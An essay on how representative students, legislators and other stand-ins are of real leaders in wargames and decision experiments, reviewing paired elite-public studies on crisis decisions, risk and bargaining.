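# Representativeness of players in strategic simulations and experiments

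## What would it take for a player to represent a decision-maker?

Governments, armed forces, universities and research institutes run games in which people play leaders facing a hypothetical crisis. Researchers and officials then draw conclusions about how real leaders would behave. How good those conclusions are depends partly on who played, and the players are seldom leaders. In a 2025 crisis simulation at Indiana University, a second-year undergraduate played the US National Security Adviser and a third-year played the president (Indiana Daily Student, 2025). At Ohio State University, a professor played the president for 48 hours, with graduate students among the other players, according to the university's Mershon Center.

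Harvard's Belfer Center had students play Cabinet members for two days in November 2024 to prepare them for senior jobs. Whether they chose as a real Cabinet would have hardly matters for that purpose, but it does matter when someone offers players' choices as evidence. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund 2021) discusses an experiment by Bayram and Graham in which students played a "top-level foreign policy advisor to the President" and recommended how the United States should fund international organisations. Bayram and Graham included a disclaimer about how far their results would generalise, but still drew inferences about the officials who make such choices. Dietrich and colleagues would have preferred the same questions to be put to staff at the US Treasury or the State Department.

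### Games, exercises and experiments

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, define a wargame by four elements: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, pointed out that a game about a natural disaster or a business negotiation would meet this definition, but a computer simulation without players would not. Schneider later told the Hoover Institution, after collecting old games for an archive, that the definition "in no way corresponds" to what people have historically meant by "wargame".

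A tabletop exercise is looser. A facilitator presents an unfolding scenario and the participants discuss, in role, how they would respond, often without anyone ruling on whether the response would have worked. Decision experiments simplify the situation. Each subject reads a short scenario, usually alone, and picks an option. The researcher randomly assigns which subjects see a particular detail, then compares the two groups' answers. An experimental wargame combines wargaming with experimental methods. The organisers run the same game many times, varying some conditions to estimate how each affects the players' decisions.

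Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend wargames for their ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour under test resembles behaviour in the world, partly because elite players resemble actual decision-makers more closely than the usual survey sample does. This advantage depends on who plays, so a wargame played by students lacks it. Such a game may still be more absorbing than a questionnaire, and its players still have to deal with one another.

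Most players are stand-ins, partly because real decision-makers are hard to recruit. Experienced officials are busy, "wary of clinical poking" and reluctant to reveal how they decide, as Hafner-Burton and co-authors put it (quoted by Dietrich and colleagues). A wargame also takes a great deal of money and staff time, even before anyone tries to find time in a general's schedule. Governments do run games with real officials, but they classify the records, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues warn that what later emerges from the archives may be a biased selection.

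Experiments also need many subjects, but a country has only one national security adviser at a time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons systems, surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament through the polling company YouGov, and chose Britain partly because such a sample was available. That is a good number of legislators for this kind of research, but it is a small sample statistically. Suppose a researcher splits them into two halves, shows each half a different scenario, and finds that about half of each group favours some action. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then roughly 18 percentage points, so an effect of 15 points could easily be mistaken for noise. The study changed its design to get more statistical power from the small sample, whereas with students or an online panel it could have recruited more people.

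### Who counts as an elite

Instead of stand-ins, researchers can use an elite sample, made up of people who hold or have held positions of authority. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) gives the strictest definition of elites in common use. As Dietrich and colleagues restate it, elites are core decision-makers who occupy top positions in social and political structures, rank highest in their branch of authority, and exercise significant influence over social and political change. Presidents and prime ministers clearly meet this definition. Dietrich and colleagues also count legislators, senior judges, ambassadors and the military representatives in foreign and defence ministries, though some of these probably do not rank highest in their branch.

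Other researchers count a much wider range of people as elites. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, use surveys of American "opinion leaders" that mix executive-branch officials and members of Congress with academics, journalists, think-tank staff, interest groups and NGOs. They call this a "heterogeneous elite" sample, a term from a 2022 article by Kertzer and Renshon. Furnas and LaPira (2021), in *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, surveyed more than 3,500 "political elites and public servants", some of them outside government. Bram ran experiments on political elites with state legislators and local politicians. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) studies MBA students at Cornell University as "future elites", because current elites are hard to reach, and then repeats the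 study with business undergraduates.

Broad definitions of "elite" can be legitimate. Kertzer and colleagues argue that the wider elite shapes which foreign-policy issues get attention and supplies the people whom governments later appoint, which makes it the right sample for a study of establishment opinion. But calling a sample "elite" doesn't make it equally authoritative on every question. A finding that "elites" would hold back from a nuclear strike might rest on the answers of cabinet ministers, councillors or editors of policy journals. Even the better samples usually consist of people some way below the top leaders. Dietrich and colleagues concede that heads of government may be out of reach and recommend advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers as proxies. A backbench MP who answers a question about launching nuclear weapons is also a proxy for the prime minister,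 although a much closer one than a student.

### Who they are, what they know, where they sit

A stand-in's temperament, demographics and outlook may differ from those of the person portrayed. Politicians and generals are on average older than students and have been through a long selection for ambition. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2019) reviewed research on how leaders' education, military service, earlier occupation, gender and race bear on their behaviour. Such differences can exist before anyone takes office. When dividing real earnings between other people, the Cornell MBA students chose more unequal divisions than the average American does, before they had any office to protect. A gap between two groups that comes from who is in them, not from the positions they hold, is a composition effect. In principle, a researcher can reduce it by comparing people of the same age, education and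 party.

Students who compete for a place in a simulation may not be typical even of students. In 2012, 140 students applied for 20 places in a one-day simulation run by the Harvard Kennedy School, in which players acted as the Cabinet during a crisis over Iran (The Harvard Crimson, 2012).

Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that highly experienced elites come closer to textbook rationality and bargain more skilfully than people without relevant experience, but are also more prone to overconfidence. They illustrate this with American policy towards North Korea between 2002 and 2006, when the signals Washington sent in the crisis changed markedly. They find the changing experience of the officials in charge a more plausible explanation than alternatives such as fatigue over Iraq. The case is useful because the decision-makers' experience varied while their offices stayed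 the same. However, it cannot show how much of the shift was due to experience, since a change of personnel also brings a change of temperament and outlook.

The hardest thing to reproduce is the decision-maker's position, which includes the people he or she answers to, the staff who prepare the options, and the interests of the institution he or she heads. Dietrich and colleagues list some of these constraints. Elected leaders and autocrats alike have to keep the support of the groups that keep them in power. An ambassador bargains within instructions from the capital, and the head of a charity cannot stray far from what donors will pay for. In Bram's experiments, local politicians, state legislators and ordinary citizens were about equally willing to entrench their own party in power, but the tendency was stronger among politicians who ran in highly competitive districts. It seems that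 the pressures of a particular position can influence politicians even when their average response matches the public's.

A game designer can write those pressures into the scenario, but only up to a point. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. In a related experiment, elites misjudged public opinion by more than the public did. So a briefing that accurately tells a student what voters want may put the student under a different pressure from the one an official feels, because the official is responding to a partly mistaken view of what voters want.

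A retired minister differs from a serving decision-maker in some of these ways but not others. In *The Wargame*, a 2026 television series from the broadcaster Sky, the former cabinet minister Michael Gove plays the prime minister and the former Foreign Office minister Sayeeda Warsi plays the attorney general as Russia attacks Britain. Tate (2026), in *Former MPs Michael Gove and Sayeeda Warsi talk terrifying new simulation TV*, describes opening moves that include a cyberattack that paralyses parts of the health service, the murder of two air force pilots and an incident at sea. Gove was never prime minister, so he is still a stand-in for that role, but he has a politician's temperament and years of experience in government. The studio cannot recreate the constraints of office. No party can remove him if he gets it wrong, no ministry's budget depends on his answer, and no permanent staff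 has spent the week narrowing his options. A former prime minister would know more about the job but would also play without these constraints.

The studio gives players a different audience, and a player who expects to be on television may have reasons for looking resolute that have nothing to do with Russia. Taylor (2026), in *Sky’s The Wargame might be prescient*, thought the series felt like a campaign for public support for defence spending.

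Serving officials are somewhat better placed. They still have a career and an institution to think of, and may guard their words, but their moves in a game bind nobody. Tecott argues that if a scenario involves the destruction of cities and millions of deaths, it is "still a leap" to suppose that players think as policymakers would if it really happened. That objection applies to every player pool, so better recruitment does not answer it.

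### Levels and treatment effects

Whether any of these differences invalidates a conclusion depends on the kind of conclusion. Imagine an experiment in which officials and students decide whether to order a military strike. Some read about a recent provocation by the adversary, and the others do not. The figures are invented.

| | No provocation | After a provocation | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
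| Officials who back a strike | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Students who back a strike | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |

The level is how often a group chooses something under given conditions. The treatment effect is how much the group's choices change when one condition changes. Here the students are badly wrong as a guide to the officials' level, by 20 points in either column, and exactly right as a guide to the effect of the provocation. The reason is simple subtraction. Write O and S for the shares of officials and students who back a strike, with 0 for no provocation and 1 for a provocation. Then

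(O₁ − O₀) − (S₁ − S₀) = (O₁ − S₁) − (O₀ − S₀).

The left side is the difference between the two treatment effects, and the right side is the change in the gap between the groups. If the students are too dovish by the same amount in both conditions, their dovishness cancels out.

Claims about what players usually do apply to decision-makers only if the behavior is equally common in both groups. Someone with only the students' answers would report that most players hold back without a provocation, but most officials did the opposite. The same problem affects "players usually race", a typical finding from games about artificial intelligence, where racing means speeding up development at the expense of precaution because a rival might get there first. If the player pool is unusually cautious or competitive, the finding describes that pool and may not hold for decision-makers. By contrast, "uncertainty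 makes players more cautious" compares players with others from the same pool. It can be true of decision-makers who start from a quite different level of caution, as long as uncertainty shifts them in the same direction. The claim "uncertainty cuts racing by 15 points" also requires the shift to be the same size.

Equal effects are a weaker requirement than equal levels, but that requirement can still fail for purely arithmetic reasons. If 95% of officials backed a strike from the start, a provocation could add at most 5 points, however much it angered them. Teams can also respond differently even when their individual members respond identically. Suppose that five people vote independently and the majority decides. With the figures in the table, a team of students would strike in about 32% of games without a provocation and 59% with one, a rise of 28 points. A team of officials would go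 from 68% to 90%, a rise of 21 points (both rises are calculated before rounding). The student team's rise is larger because support among individual students crosses 50%, where a majority vote is most sensitive to changes, while support among officials starts above 50% and moves further away from it.

The more serious threat is that officials and stand-ins may react differently to the same news. Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis of paired experiments suggests that this is uncommon, but one would expect it for some treatments. Information that voters oppose a war should matter more to someone who needs their votes. Expertise also matters, and this is the stronger part of Dietrich and colleagues' criticism of the funding experiment. Bayram and Graham told students either that the United States and the other member states agreed about an organisation's policies and budget or that they disagreed.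 Students who know little else about the organisation will naturally want to restrict the money when they hear that its other members disagree with their country. A Treasury official who has sat through years of such disagreements might not react at all.

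## Do officials respond to experiments as ordinary citizens do?

Most of the evidence on whether officials and stand-ins react differently to the same news comes from paired experiments, in which researchers run the same experiment on two groups, such as legislators and voters, and compare the treatment effects.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected such experiments in "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2022). Guntermann and Lenz (2022) describe his rules and results in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* before re-examining them. Kertzer included an experiment if it assigned treatments at random and was run on both political elites and a comparison sample. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and the like. The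 comparison sample could be the general public or a convenience sample, meaning people who are easy to recruit, such as students.

These rules yielded 162 treatments from 26 studies. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the comparison group in 39 cases (24%). After a correction for the number of tests, the difference remained significant in 19 cases (11.7%). Kertzer concluded that 88% of the time the effects in elite samples "do not significantly differ in magnitude" from those in mass samples.

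The correction matters because a difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. At that standard, 162 comparisons between identical groups would produce about eight significant results on average. Kertzer used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a researcher reports. The researcher ranks the results from least to most compatible with chance. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold for the first result is a probability under chance of 0.05 divided by 162, or about 0.0003. The threshold is twice as high for the second result, three times as high for the third, and so on, reaching about 0.006 for the 19th. The researcher finds the lowest-ranked result that meets its threshold and keeps it along with every result ranked above it.

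This method is useful for deciding which differences to believe, but it undercounts the real ones. If chance accounts for at most about eight of the original 39 differences, then about 30 comparisons probably involve a real difference, even though only 19 are secure individually. Neither number includes differences too small for the samples to detect.

### What happened when others rechecked the count

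Guntermann and Lenz registered their plan in advance, then read each study to decide which treatments to count. They removed 23 of the 162. Twelve came from one study of newspaper opinion pieces, whose authors expected an article on one issue to change readers' views of that issue and no other. These 12 tests were placebos because they measured effects on the other issues, and if neither elites nor the public changed their views, the result would look like agreement between the two groups. Six more measured whether subjects had absorbed the treatment, not what they decided. Three measured opinions of a questionnaire or of experiments on elites.

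The exclusions changed little, and the corrected share stayed at 12%. Guntermann and Lenz then pooled similar treatments and outcomes where a study contained several, combining them into one estimate that gave more weight to the more precise results. This reduced 139 comparisons to 90 and raised the corrected share to 23%. The share rose partly because merging several null results into one shrinks the total. But the number of differences that survived correction also rose, from 16 to 21, which suggests that some of the original comparisons had missed real differences because their elite samples were small.

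They then looked at particular kinds of study within the pooled set.

| Comparisons | Number | Significant difference | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 39 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
| After exclusions | 139 | 36 (26%) | 16 (12%) |
| After exclusions and pooling | 90 | 32 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Elites took part in person | 52 | 14 (27%) | 10 (19%) |
| More than 50 elites | 69 | 27 (39%) | 18 (26%) |
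| Well-established psychological biases left out | 66 | 27 (41%) | 20 (30%) |
| Study reported a manipulation check | 13 | 6 (46%) | 6 (46%) |
| Treatment moved the public | 28 | 13 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Treatment moved elites | 30 | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

Differences between officials and ordinary citizens were slightly rarer when officials took part in person. This is surprising, because the researcher then knows that no assistant filled in the form, and any special quality of officials might be expected to show most clearly. Differences were more common when experiments on well-known psychological biases were left out, as Guntermann and Lenz predicted. Those biases had already been found to affect elites and the public alike, so including them had raised the count of similar responses.

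They concluded that Kertzer's claim holds up under these checks. Even in the pooled set, more than three quarters of the comparisons show no significant difference. But they question what the absence of a difference means, because of the results in the last two rows of the table.

### Experiments that moved nobody

If officials and citizens each receive a briefing and nobody in either group reads it, the treatment effect is zero in both groups. The experiment is then counted as a case in which the two groups respond alike, although it shows only that neither responded.

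*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023. The researchers showed some officials a prompt about the long-term effects of AI, but it had no statistically significant effect on their beliefs about what AI will do. If the prompt had also had no effect on a public sample, the two results would have counted as agreement, but they would not show whether officials and citizens respond alike to information that does change minds.

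Much of Kertzer's collection may be like this. Guntermann and Lenz found 28 treatments with a significant effect on the public and 30 with a significant effect on elites. They give the total number of treatments as 139 in one place and 162 in another, but the counts seem to come from the pooled set of 90. Even out of 90, only about a third of the treatments had a significant effect on each group. The two groups' responses differed significantly in 7% of cases where the treatment significantly affected neither group, compared with 63% where it affected both.

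A null result can still show a similarity between officials and citizens if both groups took in the news and then disregarded it. To find out whether they did, a researcher needs a manipulation check, a question that tests whether subjects noticed or believed what the experiment varied. Only 13 of the effects came with one, too few to support firm conclusions.

The 63% figure should not replace Kertzer's 12%, however, because selecting treatments that had a significant effect can itself inflate the differences between officials and the public. If a treatment truly raises support by 10 points in both groups, and a study tests it on 117 officials (the number of British MPs in the study of automated nuclear weapons), the estimate for officials must reach about 18 points to be significant. Almost every study that reaches significance therefore overstates the effect, with an average estimate of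 about 23 points. The public's estimate, which played no part in the selection, still averages 10, so the groups appear to differ by 13 points even though they respond identically.

Selection also favours real differences over real similarities. A treatment that affects officials but not the public has a good chance of entering the group of 30, while one that affects neither has almost no chance.

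Still, selection can't account for all 19 differences in that group. If officials and the public had responded identically to every treatment, we would expect only four or five significant differences among all 90 pooled comparisons, but Guntermann and Lenz found 19 among these 30 alone. So officials do respond differently to some treatments that work, and such differences are probably more common than Kertzer's headline figure suggests, but nobody can yet say by how much.

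### What a small elite sample can rule out

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. It is low in much of social science. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate by Arel-Bundock and colleagues that power averages 11% in political science. High power is especially hard to achieve in paired experiments, because the researcher has to estimate the difference between two effects, and one of the two samples is nearly always small.

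An experiment with 117 officials and 1,000 citizens can easily miss a real difference in how the two groups respond. If roughly half of each group favours some action, and a piece of news raises support by 15 points among the citizens but has no effect on the officials, the experiment would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Recruiting more citizens would hardly help, because about 90% of the uncertainty comes from the small sample of officials. Even if the researcher knew the public's response exactly, the chance of detecting the difference would rise only to about 37%.

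A finding of no significant difference does not establish that two groups are the same. To establish that, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which means naming in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then showing that the whole margin of error around the estimate falls within that limit. In the example, the margin of error (the 90% interval that such tests normally use) extends 16 points on either side of the estimate. The study therefore could not show that officials and citizens respond alike to within 15 points, even if it estimated the difference at exactly zero. Showing that they respond alike to within 5 points would take more than 1,000 officials, even if the estimate were exactly zero and the public's response were already known, and the House of Commons has only 650 members.

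An experiment with the same 117 officials and 1,000 citizens would detect a 30-point difference about 87% of the time. If officials routinely responded very differently from everyone else, experiments of this size would usually have shown it. However, many of the elite samples were smaller. Limiting the analysis to samples of more than 50 elites changed the results little, but 50 is still a small sample.

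Combining the studies only partly solves the problem. A few very large experiments found differences close to zero, and they dominate any average that weights studies by their precision. When Guntermann and Lenz gave each comparison equal weight, the average difference was larger. Each experiment tests a different treatment, so a precise estimate for one is weak evidence of how officials would respond to another.

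### Agreement on the issues

Kertzer's article also compares the foreign policy opinions of elites and the public outside of experiments. It draws on 12 rounds of parallel American surveys between 1975 and 2018, with 5,741 foreign-policy elites, 20,479 members of the public and 1,504 matched questions. The correlation between elite and public answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for respondents' demographics, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in elite answers that one could predict from the public's. That share was about 14% in 2016 before adjustment, and at least 58% in every survey after it.

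The gap between elites and the public narrowed a great deal among people with similar demographics, which suggests that much of the disagreement was a composition effect. Elites seem to differ from the public largely because they come disproportionately from certain parts of it. If expertise or office had caused the gap, it would have stayed as wide between, for example, 55-year-old graduates at the State Department and 55-year-old graduates who sell insurance.

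The inference is not conclusive. Education is both a demographic characteristic and a source of knowledge, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effect of expertise along with the effect of background. The surveys also record opinions, so they can't show what a minister would do with a department to defend and an election coming.

Guntermann and Lenz tested the same idea by comparing the average answers of elites and the public in the control groups of Kertzer's experiments, which had not received the treatment. Before any adjustment for demographics, the correlation was 0.87, or 0.86 without the placebos and other excluded cases. Only some of the experiments dealt with foreign policy, so the similarity seems to extend to other subjects.

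Even when the correlation is high, there can still be a large and constant gap in levels. Suppose that 35%, 55% and 75% of the public support three different policies, while the figures for officials are 15%, 35% and 55%. The correlation is exactly 1, as it would be for any constant gap, but support is 20 points lower among officials each time, and the middle policy has majority support among the public but not among officials. Correlations also tend to be higher when the questions vary widely, because almost everyone agrees with some propositions and almost nobody with others. That may be why the control groups, with their mixture of topics, produced a higher correlation than Kertzer's unadjusted surveys.

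### Politicians and their own advantage

In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) compared American politicians with the public in five experiments on political fairness. The treatments clearly worked, so these experiments are more informative than most of those in Kertzer's collection.

Three of the experiments described proposals that would weaken the minority party. In one, the governor would appoint everyone on the committee that draws voting districts, replacing a bipartisan committee of legislators. In another, the top local official would add hand-picked members to the governing board. Some respondents read that their own party was in control and would benefit, while the others did not learn which party it was. Learning that their own party would benefit raised support by about 17 points among 432 local officials, 12 points among state legislators and 11 points among 829 members of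 the public. The effect was about six points larger among local officials than among the public, but with samples of this size that gap may be noise.

Legislators were less supportive of tilting the rules than the public was. On Bram's scale, where 0 means strong opposition and 1 strong support, partisan advantage raised legislators' average from 0.34 to 0.46 and the public's from 0.44 to 0.56. A researcher who had only the public's answers would have estimated the effect on legislators almost exactly, but would have wrongly concluded that the average legislator ended up mildly in favour rather than mildly against. Some of the gap in support may come from the design, since the public answered four scenarios and the legislators only two of them. The public sample was also an online panel of volunteers, which Bram recruited to compare treatment effects and not to measure opinion.

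The politicians who took part may not have been typical of politicians either. Only 3.7% of the local officials invited to the first survey completed it, and about 5% of the state legislators whom Bram emailed responded. Of the 308 legislators who responded, 62 came from New Hampshire, which has an unusually large legislature.

Officials' answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Bram put general questions about majority rule and minority rights, politicians gave more principled answers than the public, as in earlier decades. Bram suspects that politicians know better than most people which answers are respectable. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask officials directly how restrained they would be.

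In the other two experiments, 460 local officials and 947 members of the public chose between two possible futures. Each future combined a result of the 2024 presidential election, a result of the local election, a change to election law and a change in pay, all varied at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose a future that includes it.

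| Effect on the chance of choosing a future | Local officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Own party wins the presidency and Congress | +57 points | +34 points |
| Law bans all opposing candidates statewide | −20 points | −8 points |

Both groups wanted to win more than they wanted to keep their opponents on the ballot. But the officials reacted much more strongly to both features, so a study of citizens alone would have correctly predicted the direction of the officials' reactions but badly underestimated their size. One possible reason is that the officials were largely indifferent to pay, perhaps because many of them earn little from their posts, whereas a 20% pay cut reduced the public's chance of choosing a future by 25 percentage points. In a forced choice, people who care less about one feature can respond more strongly to the others. The officials' stronger reaction to the ban may therefore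 be partly due to their small salaries, and doesn't necessarily show a deeper attachment to democracy.

The evidence that electoral competition strengthens this tendency among politicians is weaker. In the most competitive counties, local officials raised their support by about 19 points when their party would benefit, while in the least competitive counties the treatment made little difference. However, this contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.124).

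### Interventions and nuclear threats

Two recent papers include paired experiments on military crises, which are a more common subject of wargames than local government. In 2018, Kertzer and colleagues asked 588 American foreign-policy leaders and 1,000 adults whether the United States should send its military to push an invading army out of another country. Half of each group read that NATO supported the intervention and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's endorsement clearly raised support in both groups, which answers one of Guntermann and Lenz's complaints, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them.

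Leaders were less supportive of the intervention than the public when NATO opposed it, but about equally supportive when NATO endorsed it. The estimated effect of NATO's position was therefore larger among leaders, though the difference in effects was too small to be statistically significant with nearly 600 leaders in the sample. A game that used ordinary citizens would probably show correctly that allied support matters, but would overstate how willing the foreign-policy establishment is to intervene without it.

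*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) surveyed British MPs and two representative samples of the British public about a more extreme decision. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and warned NATO countries, including Britain, not to take certain military steps to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the threat was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear with humans controlling the launch, or nuclear with the launch handed to an automated system.

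MPs and the public both found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones, and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also provided some evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more credible or effective, although Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". On these points, the public's responses were a fair guide to the direction of the MPs' responses.

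Members of the public were significantly more likely to expect an accidental nuclear launch when the threat was automated than when it was not, but the effect among MPs was not significant. This does not show that the two groups differ, because with only 117 MPs, an effect as large as the public's could easily have failed to reach significance. Showing a difference would require comparing the two effects directly, and with so few MPs that test would probably detect only a large one. If the groups do differ, politicians may have more faith in military systems, or may have thought about the question before.

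## In which decisions do officials and executives differ from students?

An average over many kinds of experiment can hide large differences in a few of them. Officials might respond to an ally's endorsement much as other people do, but bargain harder or order an attack more readily. Students are also an unusual comparison group. They are younger and better educated than most adults and have less work experience, so a gap between officials and students may result as much from the students' characteristics as from the officials'.

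### Whether to act at all

The best-known warning against student players comes from a study of counterterrorism. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same decision problem to a group of military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers.

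The officers also satisficed more than the students did, settling for an option that was good enough instead of comparing the options to find the best one (maximising). If this carries over to games, a team of students may spend longer weighing alternatives than a team of officers would, and may be more likely to choose none of them.

Mintz and colleagues concluded that using students to play national security policymakers may bias the results, though students might reasonably represent the public. The warning is sound for levels, such as how often players choose to act. But the officers' stronger preference for "doing something" doesn't measure aggression, because the phrase can mean anything from a warning to an air strike. The comparison also doesn't show why the officers preferred action. Training could explain it, and so could the age, sex and politics of people who choose a military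 career. Officers also usually advise on such decisions while a civilian makes them, so the difference between students and generals may not match the difference between students and presidents.

### Risk and failing projects

There is more evidence on elected politicians, though much of it compares them with citizens rather than students. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave four decision tasks to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to citizens of the same countries. The table draws on the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The number of legislators ranged from 154 in the gains-and-losses task to 382 in the loan programme task, and each task had more than 1,500 citizens.

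| Task | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Put more money into an underperforming loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Choose a gamble when the outcomes are described as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Choose a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Keep whichever economic plan is described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum that makes a two-year wait worthwhile | $14.3m | $14.6m |

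Only the loan programme produced a clear difference. Respondents read that the government had lent small businesses $500 million and had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million, which it projected would recover the whole shortfall and the new money. Sheffer and Loewen's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) describes the legislators as more strongly drawn to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it.

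That interpretation is open to doubt. The department projected that the extra $100 million would bring back $150 million in one version and $300 million in the other, so anyone who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes. But the programme had already missed one projection, so the task may measure faith in official forecasts as much as attachment to past spending. Legislators also supported the extension slightly less often when the shortfall was $200 million (81%) than when it was $50 million (86%), though the difference was not significant. If past spending were the attraction, one would expect the larger shortfall to attract more votes. Every version of the scenario included a shortfall.

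Neither economic ideology nor age and sex explains the gap in support between legislators and citizens. Even among legislators who disliked government intervention in the economy, 81% backed the extension, compared with 71% of citizens. Comparing legislators with citizens of the same age and sex generally made little difference to the results. Nationality mattered more. Support among Canadian legislators (75%) was closer to that of Israeli citizens (84%) than to that of Canadian citizens (60%).

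Half the respondents also read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Support for the extension fell from 86% to 81% among legislators and from 72% to 70% among citizens. A larger drop would be expected among legislators, who have to fight elections, but only the citizens' drop was statistically significant, because there were more than ten times as many citizens.

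The task about gains and losses is a version of the "Asian disease" problem, in which people choose between a public-health programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Some read how many people each option would save, and others read how many would die. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to gamble more when they read about deaths. The wording shifted legislators' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35, so here the citizens gave a good estimate of the effect on legislators. The legislators' figure is rough, however, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

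Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians favour the status quo more than citizens do and have different preferences about the future. Both differences are small. The three-point gap in favouring the status quo comes mostly from Canada, and in Belgium the citizens favoured it slightly more than the legislators. In the task about the future, respondents could build a community centre for $10 million in six months or wait two years for a larger sum, and on average the two groups wanted almost the same premium for waiting. That average excludes people who gave contradictory answers, about half of the citizens and 30% of the legislators. Legislators may be more careful thinkers, but they also answered in face-to-face interviews, while the citizens completed an online survey unsupervised.

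In *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, Vis and Stolwijk compared elected members of Dutch municipal councils with students from three Dutch universities. Both groups were more willing to gamble when the outcomes were worded as losses, but the shift was 17 points among the politicians and 33 among the students. An experiment with only students would have found the correct direction of the politicians' shift but nearly doubled its size.

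The difference between the two shifts is quite uncertain. According to the chapter's abstract, 211 politicians and 260 students took part. If each person saw only one version of the question, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, slightly more than the difference itself. Still, an earlier experiment found a difference in the same direction. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) tested prospect theory, the standard account of how people depart from textbook rationality when they face risk, on members of the Dutch parliament. The members departed from textbook rationality in the same ways as students, but somewhat less.

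The members of parliament differed from the students partly in how they treated probabilities. Most people give very small chances too much weight and very large ones too little. According to Vis and Stolwijk's summary of the result, the members of parliament did this less than the students. That could matter a great deal in a game about rare disasters. Suppose a briefing puts the chance that a naval blockade leads to nuclear war at 2%. A player who reacts as though the chance were 10% may call off a blockade that an official, who takes the figure closer to face value, would order.

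Politicians may also like risk more than other people do. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed members of the Bundestag in late 2011. The members were far more risk-loving than average people and significantly more so than the self-employed, a group one would expect to tolerate risk. Standing for election risks one's career, so cautious people may never become candidates. The survey relied on self-reported attitudes, though. In the disease problem, legislators gambled 63% of the time and citizens 54%, but the sample of legislators was small, so the difference is uncertain.

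### Bargaining over a fixed sum

Economists study bargaining with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, and a proposer who knew this would offer only that. Real players usually offer close to half and reject very low offers.

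If experience brings people closer to textbook self-interest, experienced negotiators should accept smaller shares than students do. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, tested this by comparing 132 college students with 102 people from policy and business, both American and non-American, who had an average of 21 years' experience. Of the 102, 67, including former members of Congress, had held senior government posts, 27 were corporate strategists, and eight came from think tanks and NGOs. Everyone played both proposer and responder, bargaining over a $100 prize to be awarded later by lottery. As responders, they named the smallest share they would accept.

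On average, the elites demanded more than the students ($31 against $25) and also offered more ($43 against $39). Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The gap in demands is about a third of a standard deviation, so if the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite would demand more than a randomly chosen student only about 60% of the time. Elite pairs might reach agreement about as often as student pairs, since the average offer exceeded the average demand by $12 among elites and $14 among students.

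The elites' tougher demands are puzzling because elites scored higher than students on tests of patience and strategic thinking, and in both groups the patient and strategic players tended to demand less. The patience test offered 20 choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum, which varied, in 60 days. Elites chose to wait in about three more of the 20 choices than students did. The test of strategic thinking was a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to guess at random, and so to average 50, will pick 33. Someone who expects the others to work that out will pick 22. The share of players who seemed to guess at random was about 29 percentage points lower among elites than among students.

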